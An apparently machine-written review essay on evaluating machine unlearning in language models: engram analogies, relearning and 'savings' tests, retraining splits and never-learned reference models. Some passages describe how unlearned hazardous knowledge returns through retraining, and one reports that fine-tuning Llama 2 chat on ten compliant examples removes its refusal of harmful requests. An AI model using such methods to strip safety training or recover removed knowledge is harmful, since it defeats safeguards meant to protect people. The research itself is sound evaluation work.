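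Choosing a fair comparison topic is hard. Peleg and colleagues computed the difference vector between each question and its renamed copy, then tested whether the vectors for one topic point the same way. In all ten models they tested, the vectors for Harry Potter were more alike than those for TOFU's authors, which the models had not seen in training. Peleg and colleagues interpret this as a sign of knowledge. But their 96 Harry Potter questions involve many of the same characters, so the same replacement, "Harry Potter" by "Alex Ryden", recurs often. The 100 TOFU questions were drawn at random across many authors, each with a different replacement. Repeatedly swapping one name for another should give similar vectors even in a model with no knowledge of either. A hundred questions about one invented fictional world would be a better match.

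Peleg and colleagues' results after unlearning give another reason for caution, because steering worked better in models that scored higher on one of their measures of scatter (correlation 0.48). If scatter were simply a sign of ignorance, steering should have worked less well in those models. They suggest that scattered activations might give an attacker more directions to exploit, but say they have not tested this.

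The last row of the table matters most because it covers every source of a right answer other than memory, including sources nobody has thought of. The comparison model has to go through the full procedure, so if the researchers tuned the strength of the push on the forgotten questions, they have to tune it again for the comparison model on the same questions. Peleg and colleagues agree that a model trained without the topic would be the ideal reference, but consider it too expensive. That is true for Harry Potter, but for two invented authors, training one takes only one more round of fine-tuning.

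### Silent memories in a small network

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) argues that retrieval, not storage, limits what people remember, and uses a simulation to make an explicit comparison with silent engrams. The simulated network had 64 hidden units and learned two tasks in turn, first telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, then telling a T-shirt from a pair of trousers. Its accuracy on the first task reached about 99 percent, then fell to about 9 percent after it learned the second.

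Gershman and colleagues treat each layer's weights as a list of memories. Training changes a weight matrix step by step, and each step adds the product of the layer's input $x_n$ and an error signal $e_n$. After training,

$$W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^\top e_n, \qquad xW = xW_0 + \sum_n (x \cdot x_n)\, e_n.$$

The second equation works as a lookup. It compares the new input $x$ with every past input $x_n$, which acts as a key, and adds up the stored values $e_n$, weighted by how well their keys match $x$. On this view, the Task 1 entries are still in the sum after Task 2, but the later entries outweigh them. Gershman and colleagues multiplied the Task 1 entries by a number $\beta$, which they call an "optogenetic strength". As $\beta$ rose above 1, the network could do Task 1 again without retraining.

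The trouble is that a sum does not preserve its parts. Let $\Delta_1$ be the total change from Task 1 and $\Delta_2$ the total change from Task 2. The amplified matrix is

$$W_0 + \beta\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 = W + (\beta - 1)\Delta_1.$$

Scaling the Task 1 weight change $\Delta_1$ by $\beta$ requires a record of the training, because the final weights do not store $\Delta_1$ separately. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, gains 3 in Task 1 and loses 3 in Task 2. It ends at 0, as if it had never learned anything. Setting $\beta = 2$ doubles the Task 1 change and brings the weight to $2 \times 3 - 3 = 3$, which restores the "memory" even though the final weight held no trace of it.

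The simulation copies Task 1 back in from a record of $\Delta_1$, so it would succeed even after complete erasure. That record contains the connections themselves, whereas the label in a mouse only identifies cells, and the effect of the light depends on whatever connections those cells still have.

The network may well still retain some of what it learned in Task 1. It had four possible outputs, two for digits and two for clothes, so its 9 percent accuracy is well below the 25 percent expected from random choice. It was probably classifying most digits as T-shirts or trousers. Comparing only the two digit outputs would show whether it could still tell a 0 from a 1, and that test needs no record of the training.

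### An engram written as a matrix

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, take four criteria from neuroscience and turn them into conditions on a trained network's weights. For a memory of cats in an image classifier, they are:

- *Specificity*: the engram has no effect on images of other things.
- *Reactivation*: it reproduces the internal activity that cat images cause.
- *Sufficiency*: adding it to a network that has not learned cats makes the network recognise them.
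- *Necessity*: removing it from the trained network abolishes that ability.

Mouse experiments test sufficiency by stimulating engram cells, and necessity by silencing or killing them. Kwon and colleagues combine all four conditions into one least-squares problem for each weight matrix $W$. If the columns of $X^+$ are the layer's inputs for cat images and those of $X^-$ its inputs for everything else, their estimate of the engram is

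$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}, \qquad \Sigma^{\pm} = X^{\pm}X^{\pm\top},$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. In effect, the formula divides the weights according to who uses them. If only cat images activate some input direction, the engram gets all of the weight along it. If cats account for a quarter of the activity there, it gets a quarter.

Most of the experiments remove engrams. In a classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, subtracting one class's engram sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely intact. With 100 classes, those closely related to the removed class, as maple is to oak, lost an average of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and unrelated classes lost almost nothing. Some evidence also comes from adding engrams. In a network that reconstructs faces, strengthening the engram for glasses made the glasses more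 pronounced.

Kwon and colleagues also removed 20 TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B. Verbatim recall fell to 0.03, on a scale where 0 matches a model never trained on those authors and 1 matches the original. This was lower than with any of the eight unlearning methods they compared. However, their method scored 0.65 on privacy, where 1 means the treated model is indistinguishable from the never-trained one, and the best alternative scored 0.95. Changing only the attention query and key matrices and the MLP gate matrix worked as well overall as changing every layer. Leaving those three out made the unlearning mostly fail.

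These tests are good for finding where a network keeps something it is known to have, but they don't carry over directly to a model that seems to have forgotten. The formula needs only the weights and the activity that the inputs cause, so it returns an engram for any set of inputs. A model that has never read about a TOFU author would still process the questions somehow, and the formula would assign part of its weights to them, so a nonzero $W^+$ is not evidence of memory. The sufficiency test has the same problem as all transplants, because it moves weights from a network that has the memory into one that lacks it.

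A closer counterpart to stimulating a silent engram would be to compute $W^+$ from the unlearned model's own weights and strengthen it there:

$$W' = W + \alpha W^+.$$

This step uses nothing from the original model, so any answer that appeared would have to come from the unlearned model's weights or from the question. Repeating the step on a model trained without data about the author would show how often the question alone is enough to produce the answer.

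## Better questions and faster relearning as tests of storage

Strengthening an engram inside a network requires access to its weights. Psychologists could not look inside their subjects' memories, so they relied on behaviour. They asked for the memory again with a better cue, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with category names, or they taught the material again and measured how much faster people learned it. Both tests also work on language models, but both can give false positives, because a good cue may make the answer easy to guess and reteaching may restore a memory that had been lost.

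### Ten questions for each fact

Calderon and colleagues used better cues on a large scale in the study that found access failures in models nobody had tampered with. They took their 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, because the models had very probably trained on it, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions are:

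- Two that include the opening of the Wikipedia article. One stops just before Paterson's name and leaves the model to continue, while the other asks for the bassist's name.
- Four open questions without the article. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed.
- Four multiple-choice versions of those open questions.

Each of the 13 models answered each question eight times. If $c$ answers were right and $i$ were wrong, the grade was

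$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A model passed a question if $g$ was above 0.5. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one question with the article. It counted as known only if the model passed all four open questions, because a model that knows a fact should not depend on the wording.

The table gives the results for four of the models. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

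| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 44% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each question independently, it would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99 percent of the time, but all four recall questions only 66 percent of the time. The size of the gap therefore means little by itself. But if a model can supply a fact after the article and not in answer to a plain question, it has an access failure on the plain question, however strict the rules are.

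Recall failures were also more common for obscure facts. GPT-5 had encoded 98 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 91 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 78 percent of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 53 percent of those from the obscure ones. Most of the obscure facts it failed to recall were therefore encoded, although in an ordinary test they would look like missing knowledge.

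### What the cue gives away

All of this depends on the article prompting recall without giving away the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that a reader could not guess from the preceding text, and their automatic checks kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. However, a language model made those judgments, and they did not run the questions on a model that had never read the articles, so they could not measure how often guessing succeeds.

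Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, supplied about 15 percent of the facts, including any it had really learned. This gives a rough estimate of the guessing rate, though the rate for GPT-5 could be higher because a stronger model would guess better. The correction for guessing used with the logit lens also works here. If GPT-5 supplied 95 percent of the facts and could guess 15 percent of those it had not stored, it had stored (0.95 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 94 percent. Even if it could guess half of the unstored facts, the figure would be 90 percent. Guessing therefore does not change the conclusion that GPT-5 had stored nearly everything in the benchmark.

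The guessing rate matters much more in a model that has undergone unlearning. If such a model supplied 30 percent of its forgotten facts after reading the original passage, a guessing rate of 15 percent would mean it had stored only about 18 percent of them. If the guessing rate were 30 percent, the result would not be evidence of storage.

GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when questions followed the order of the article and 74 percent when they reversed it. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 86 percent in the original order and 91 percent in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the link in both directions and that only recall fails in reverse.

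Guessing among four options cannot explain a score of 91 percent, but the score doesn't show that the model stored the link from bassist to band. The model can answer by recalling the bassist of each band listed. That uses only the link from band to bassist, which the questions with the article had already shown to be stored. As Meng and colleagues noted, a model can store the two directions separately, so the failure on open reverse questions may be a storage failure for the reverse link.

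### Letting the model find its own cue

Thinking, which needs no outside cue, produced right answers for 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, in models designed to reason before they answer. For facts that did not count as encoded, the figure was about 5 to 15 percent. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. They compare it to a person with a word on the tip of the tongue, who thinks of related things until the word comes.

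The comparison with unencoded facts is a useful control because a model can also work out, by reasoning, an answer it never stored. If thinking yields the right answer for 50 percent of encoded facts and 10 percent of unencoded ones, a success would multiply the odds that the fact was stored by five. The real figure may be lower, because a fact that is easy to guess from the article is more likely to be classed as encoded and may also be easier to work out. Facts that never appeared in the training data would make a better comparison.

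Both cues are easy to try on an unlearned model, and they test for a stored fact more thoroughly than repeating the question does. The learned prefixes that recovered edited facts extend the same idea to cues that no one could write in words. If every cue fails, the fact may be gone, or the right cue may not have been found. Relearning is another way to look for a trace of the fact.

### Savings

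The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense words until he could recite them perfectly, waited until he could no longer recall them, and then learned them again. He reported in 1885 that relearning always took less work. Psychologists call the difference *savings* and usually express it as a fraction:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{effort to learn} - \text{effort to relearn}}{\text{effort to learn}}.$$

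If a list takes 20 readings to learn the first time and 12 to relearn, the savings are 40 percent. The measure is sensitive enough to detect a trace in someone who recalls nothing. But practice alone can make a person better at learning lists, so relearning should be compared with learning a new list of the same kind. Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, note that savings have appeared in many kinds of learning and in several species.

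Faster relearning, measured against a proper comparison, shows that some of the memory survived but not how much. The memory may have mostly decayed, leaving remnants that make it quicker to rebuild, or it may be intact, in which case relearning only has to restore access.

Rosiles and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Aplysia californica*, a sea slug. The slug pulls in its siphon, a tube it uses to expel water, when its tail gets a weak shock. After four rounds of strong shocks to one side of its body, it holds the siphon in for longer when the tail gets a weak shock on that side. A day after training, the 16 slugs in the savings group held the siphon in 5.4 seconds longer than before on the trained side and no longer than before on the other. After a week, the difference between the sides was 0.3 seconds, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

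As a reminder, the slugs then got two moderate shocks to the middle of the tail, which have no long-term effect in untrained slugs. A day later, the difference between the sides in the trained slugs was back to 3.0 seconds. Shocks to the middle carry no information about which side was trained, so that information must have been in the slugs all week. This makes the test much better controlled than an ordinary relearning experiment.

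To find out whether the reminder had rebuilt the memory, Rosiles and colleagues measured gene activity in the nerve cells involved. Forming a long-term memory changes the activity of many genes, so rebuilding one should do the same. A day after ordinary training, 148 gene transcripts (the RNA copies that cells make from active genes) had clearly changed, but none had clearly changed a day after the reminder. Across those 148 transcripts, the changes after the reminder had almost no correlation with those after new learning (0.04). An earlier group of newly trained slugs had given a correlation of 0.95, so the method could detect a match. Rosiles and colleagues concluded that the memory had stayed largely intact and retrieval had failed.

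They also admitted that the experiment had less statistical power than planned and could have missed some changes. The returned memory was only about half as strong as a new one, which would make its gene activity harder to detect.

A follow-up, *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* (Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), makes the inference less secure. It examined slugs five days after training, when their responses were still almost 50 percent longer than at the start. None of the 1,198 transcripts that change on the first day was still clearly changed, even in the slugs that had forgotten least. A slug can therefore remember its training without this gene activity, so the absence of that activity after forgetting doesn't show whether the trace remains.

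The 2020 argument still partly holds, because it concerned the day after the reminder, when new learning would normally have changed gene activity. But a reminder might repair a damaged trace using proteins already in the cell, without much new gene activity. The behavioural result is stronger than the genetic one because it shows that something specific to the trained side lasted the week, though it may not have been the whole memory.

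### Relearning without a baseline

Researchers now often test unlearned language models the same way, by retraining them on some of the forgotten material, or on something related, and watching how quickly the rest returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models repeatedly regained much of the forgotten knowledge from very little data.

A model that never knew a fact will also learn it if training includes the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this its main objection to retraining tests and to some prompts, because they add new information to the model that is then mistaken for information it already had. The paper proposes a principle of "minimal information injection", that a test should not add information to the model.

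Measuring how fast a model relearns a fact, instead of its final accuracy, helps only if there is another speed to compare it with, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* If a model relearns a fact in 50 training steps, that could be faster or slower than it would learn a fact it had never seen. A developer can also design an unlearning method to make later training difficult, and the model would then relearn slowly even if it had kept everything.

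*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares how quickly several unlearned versions of Llama 2 regained the TOFU answers they were supposed to have forgotten when retrained on them. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" regained the answers quickly. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, took longer, but were still faster than a model trained from scratch without those answers. Since the retraining supplied the answers in every case, only the difference in speed is evidence of a surviving trace.

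### Testing facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. They begin with a definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer wants to remove this. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method,

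$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is an exact statement of storage failure, and the small example of a ROME edit satisfies it, because the edited matrix came out the same whatever the old value had been.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment:

1. They choose facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
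2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They split the facts at random into a set $T$ for retraining and a set $V$ for testing.
4. They train the unlearned model on $T$ and measure its accuracy on $V$.

Retraining on $T$ never includes the answers in $V$, so if those answers come back, the model must already have stored them. They can come back because unlearning suppressed $T$ and $V$ together, and retraining on $T$ can undo a general tendency to suppress the forgotten facts.

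Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, WMDP questions after the removal of overlapping items, and questions from a broad exam benchmark called MMLU. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger measured success by the *recovery rate*:

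$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Retraining often still worked even when the unlearning had caused such damage.

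The 88 percent recovery rate overstates the surviving knowledge somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model scored 80 percent. A model with no knowledge would score 25 percent by guessing among four options, which would count as a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70 percent. Measured from the guessing level, the model would still have regained 83 percent of what it lost.

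### A case with nothing to find and a case with everything to find

Deeb and Roger also made up birth years for people with random names, so no year could be inferred from another. They took a model that had never seen any of these years, retrained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Retraining did not teach the model the other years. Its best test score was 31.2 percent, and picking the best of many training settings on a small test would explain why that is slightly above the 25 percent expected by chance.

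To create a case in which the facts had certainly survived, they trained a model on birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, and it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then made the model unlearn some of the birthdays, changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had learned stayed unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, against 82 percent on the ones the model was meant to keep. Retraining brought the forgotten ones back to 83 percent. The test therefore gave a high score where the facts were present and a low score where they had never been, which few of the tests on hidden states have been shown to do.

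The invented birthdays in these controls are provably independent, however, while the 88 percent recovery rate comes from real facts. No one had an otherwise identical model that lacked those facts, so it is unknown how much the model learned from retraining. Someone with a good sense of history can narrow down the year of an event they have never studied, and reasoning helps with many exam questions. Some of the recovery could therefore be general knowledge becoming usable again, though this effect would have to be very large to account for most of it.

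The results were different for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 the invented birthdays, then tried to remove them. When they used gradient difference or trained the model on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. If the original model scored close to 100 percent, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31 percent, so these facts look almost entirely lost. With RMU, the rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Models also learn about the fictional writers in TOFU through fine-tuning, so an unlearning method that removes those facts may only hide what a model learned in its original training.

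Even here, a low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this and say their test sets a higher bar but does not guarantee that the facts were removed.

Work since 2024 has found that retraining can restore forgotten facts even when the data is much less closely related to them. *BLUR* (2025) collects retraining data for four unlearning benchmarks, graded by how closely it relates to the forgotten material, and describes earlier work in which even loosely related data brought that material back. Such retraining is less likely to have taught the model the facts again, since loosely related data is unlikely to contain them. Deeb and Roger's 88 percent comes from three unlearning methods, which don't include DareU, so it is not a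 figure for unlearning in general.

### Erased knowledge in a network that people can read

In a language model, we have to infer that a fact survived from its return. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network learned a logical rule, such as "answer yes if $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $x_4$ are all true, or if $x_5, x_6, x_7$ and $x_8$ are all true". Each group of variables is a *clause* and stands for one piece of knowledge. In the trained network, some neurons have large positive weights for exactly the variables in a clause, so a person can read the clause from the weights.

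Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways, each tuned so that the network no longer detected it but still detected the rest. The first was gradient ascent. The second was to train the network further on the clause, then subtract the resulting change in weights (the *task vector*) from the original weights. The third was distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first on data without the clause. They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data. The table gives the share of runs in which the network again detected the clause at least 80 percent of the time, with the median number of passes in brackets.

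| Erased by | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 100% (9) | 46% (37) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 100% (10) | 83% (14) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

The results in the last column are surprising because the retraining data contained no examples of the erased clause. The clause could return after gradient ascent or the task vector because its weights still pointed in almost the same direction as before. The cosine distance was at most 0.017, where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. After distillation, the distance was about 1. The second network lacked the old pattern, and training on other clauses never produced it.

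The distilled network also serves as a baseline for relearning speed. When trained on all the clauses, the other networks recovered the erased one within about ten passes, but the distilled network had not learned it after 60. The other networks' faster relearning must have come from what the erasure left behind.

The measure counts only correct detections, so a network that became more likely to answer yes to anything would also pass. Kodama and colleagues do not report the false alarm rate. The distilled network is some evidence against such a bias, since the same retraining did not make it detect the clause.

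They also tested whether retraining had reversed the erasure or moved the weights at random. For each neuron and clause, they compared the change during retraining with the change during erasure, and found that 91 to 100 percent of the retraining change lay along the same line as the erasure change. This rules out random drift, but it is weaker evidence of reversal than it appears. The measure ignores sign, so moving further away would score as highly as moving back. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so any change that strengthens or weakens the whole clause will lie along nearly the same line. The return of the clause is better evidence that the weights had moved back.

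Two-layer networks are very different from language models, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over. Their experiment does show that training on other material can bring knowledge back, and that this can happen because the erasure left the knowledge almost intact.

### Forgetting that ordinary training causes and reverses

Even when nobody is trying to make a model forget, learning a new task often makes it much worse at an old one. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this decline is *spurious forgetting*, in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses its ability to apply it to the task.

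Zheng and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 to about 10 percent. They then used a split much like Deeb and Roger's, retraining the model on half of the first group and testing it on the other half. It scored nearly 100 percent when they retrained it after those 150 steps, and 96 percent when they retrained it at the end of the new training.

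The model had to write out the exact answer, such as a full date of birth, so guessing could not produce these scores, and knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. Ten percent was therefore a very poor estimate of what the model still stored, and this is among the clearest cases of access failure in a language model. The small loss by the end of training may be real.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, avoided the need to retrain on old material. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with separate lists of hometowns, employers and other details for each group. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's lists. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. The new data contained nothing about anyone in A, so the training cannot have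 taught those facts again.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact $i$ has a key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all keys share, because all the questions have the same form, and $e_i$ is particular to the fact. A weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state. Training on a new fact $b$ changes the hidden state of an old fact $a$ in proportion to the overlap of their keys, $k_b \cdot k_a$. The individual parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to $\alpha$ for every pair, and the old hidden states all move together:

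$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

Here $\dot h_a$ is the rate of change of the old hidden state and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on $a$. Suppose the scores for someone's hometown are 5 for Boston, 3 for Chicago and 1 for Lima, and the new people all come from places like Lima. A common shift that adds 6 to Lima will make the model answer "Lima" for everyone. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the fact is still stored, and removing the shift makes the model answer "Boston" again.

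The shift disappears because the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves little room for the part that distinguishes one person from another. The model needs that part to learn the new people individually, so training eventually removes the shift and the old facts return. Each old fact also drifts in its own direction, and these changes accumulate to cause the slow decline at the end.

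When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The model's forgetting therefore combined a fast access failure with a slower storage failure.

The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, but only with some training data. Palit and colleagues tracked CounterFact facts that the model already knew while training it on new ones. Recall of the old facts fell and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not remove it.

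Even then, most of the old facts had survived. Palit and colleagues recovered most of them by removing the largest rank-one component of the change that training had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The repair uses the original weights, so in principle it could restore lost information, but one direction per matrix is unlikely to hold many separate answers. The recovery with invented people is clearer evidence because it used nothing from the earlier model.

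This mechanism may also explain why Deeb and Roger's retraining works. If unlearning pushes all the forgotten facts in a common direction, training on some of them would push the rest back too, which would not happen if each fact were damaged separately. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues did not study unlearning.

### When retraining teaches a skill

Retraining can also raise a score without supplying any of the tested facts, by making the model better at answering. Palit and colleagues saw this in OLMo, where recall of the old facts rose slightly before it collapsed. Training on documents full of facts had made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer, which improved recall where it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers.

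A gain that comes from a model being readier to answer doesn't undermine a claim that the fact was stored. A model cannot produce a stranger's birth date just by being readier to answer, so if it gives the right date, the date was in its weights. The gain is a problem for the claim when the model has learned a skill that can produce the right answer without the fact, such as eliminating unlikely options or estimating a date from context. Using invented facts and open-ended questions avoids most of this problem.

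When the forgotten thing is a skill or a habit, it is harder to rule out that retraining taught it anew. Zheng and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 2 on ten examples that made it obey any request, and its rate of refusing harmful ones fell from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusal brought the rate back to about 99 percent. They interpret this as the return of safety training that had never gone away. But refusing is a simple habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never had safety training. Training such a model on the same ten refusal examples would settle the matter. The biographies don't raise this doubt, because training a model on half of a group of unrelated people cannot teach it the birthdays of the other half.

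The principle of minimal information injection should therefore limit how much the added material reveals about the facts in the test. Taken literally, it would forbid all retraining, including Deeb and Roger's, which adds hundreds of facts to the model. When the facts are random birthdays, the added ones reveal nothing about those in the test. For an ability such as writing code, Deeb and Roger concede that it is hard to find any split that works, because practice on one half of the problems makes a model better at the other half.

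## Comparison with a model that never learned the fact

Most of the false positives described so far could also occur in a model that never learned the fact. Practice on half of a set of coding problems would help a model with the other half even if it had never seen those problems, a question can hint at its own answer, and a probe can pick up answers from its training labels. The same test can therefore be given to a model that has supposedly forgotten a fact and to one that never learned it. If the first model does better, the difference has to come from what it learned.

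A *never-learned reference* is a comparison model that never learned the fact. It needs the same design as the model being tested and the same training apart from the fact, since otherwise the two could differ for other reasons. In the light experiments, the experimenters silenced CA1 in some mice during conditioning, and those mice came close to being a never-learned reference.

### What the comparison measures

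*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns the idea into a definition. Let $A(S)$ be the model that training produces from a dataset $S$, and let $M(A(S),x)$ be its score on a text $x$. The memorization of $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big],$$

the average score of models trained with $x$ minus the average score of models trained without it. As *TRAP* (2026) points out, anything a model would learn about $x$ from the rest of its data cancels in the subtraction. If a Japanese surname suggests a Japanese birthplace, it raises both averages.

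The same subtraction gives a rough estimate of how much survives unlearning. Yong and colleagues' probe recognised 98.2 percent of airplanes in the original image classifier, 45.1 percent in the one retrained without them and 70.2 percent after SSD. SSD therefore left (70.2 − 45.1)/(98.2 − 45.1), or 47 percent, of what training on airplanes had added to the probe's score. SCRUB left 2 percent.

The definition uses averages because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so a single pair of models gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Researchers also can't observe both terms for one model. Once a model has trained on a text, its score without that training is counterfactual, as *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes, and researchers have to estimate it from other models.

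Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. Unlearning is exact if the altered model's weights have the same probability distribution as those of a model trained on the retain set alone, and approximate if the two distributions are close by some stated measure. A lower score on the forgotten questions is therefore not always better, because a retrained model may still get some of them partly right, and a model that refuses them all would differ from it. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that many unlearned models ended up further from the retrained model than they had been before unlearning, even though standard metrics rated the methods as nearly optimal.

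### Why the reference is rarely available

A reference model takes little work to build when the facts are about two invented authors. But for a fact from a model's original training, someone has to find and remove every document that reveals it, then train again from the start.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included a set of inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, which the researchers had chosen in advance and some of which were repeated 256 times. Before training, they had to delete 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions. Training all the models took 200,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on their cluster of 64 GPUs. Llama 3 trained on 30 times as much text as the largest of these models.

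The study then tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on the largest model trained on the inserted texts, aiming to make it forget half of the most repeated texts and retain the other half. No method matched the reference model on the first half without also damaging retention of the second.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead left out a whole subject by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data without documents that contained keywords from hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed over 8 percent of the original training documents. The resulting model is a reference for the subject but a poor one for any single fact, because it must also have missed a lot of ordinary biology. It resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, but it could use the information when the prompt supplied it. A recovery test that puts relevant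 text in the prompt can therefore succeed on a model that never learned the information.

Most benchmarks could make more use of a reference model. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU supplies one, but that several later studies used TOFU without it. MUSE compares models with a reference to test for privacy leaks, but not to test what they remember. WMDP has no reference model. Where retraining is impossible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using a substitute and stating what it is, such as the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. That copy also lacks everything else the model has learned since, so it is only a partial match.

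### An experiment with invented facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used small models and very few facts so that they could train a reference for every case. They took nine open models from five families, each with at most 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five random seeds, for 45 combinations. In each combination, they trained the model on four invented facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with Wikipedia text. They included facts to keep because otherwise restoring the starting model would achieve perfect forgetting. The reference went through the same training without the four facts to forget. They then applied several unlearning methods at various settings, producing 820 altered models.

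A common criterion compares an altered model's output probabilities with those of a reference model that never learned the facts, using the phrasings from training. Yang and Yeung reworded the questions and found that models that looked adequate by this criterion still held the facts. Their average *surprise* at the right answer, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, was 2.82 nats below the reference model's, so the right answers were typically about 17 times as probable as they should have been. The reference was sound, but the original questions covered too few wordings. Gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppressed the facts only in the phrasings used in training. Methods that act more directly on the weights, such as subtracting a task vector, also worked on new wordings but damaged facts the model was meant to keep.

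Yang and Yeung's own test for leftover knowledge uses new wordings, and it doesn't need the retrained model. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that no model ever saw. For an altered model $C$ and the starting model $M_0$, each fact $x$ gets the score

$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{M_0}(x) - \log p_C(x),$$

which is how much more surprising the fact is to $C$ than it was to $M_0$. The starting model had seen neither kind of fact, so subtracting its score allows for some facts being easier to guess. If the forgotten facts rank significantly below the never-seen ones, $C$ still holds something about them, and the test rejects it.

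They checked this screen on models already known to have or lack the facts, with a set of wordings they used only once. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44, compared with 43 in an earlier check. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) applies the same kind of check to 12 existing metrics.

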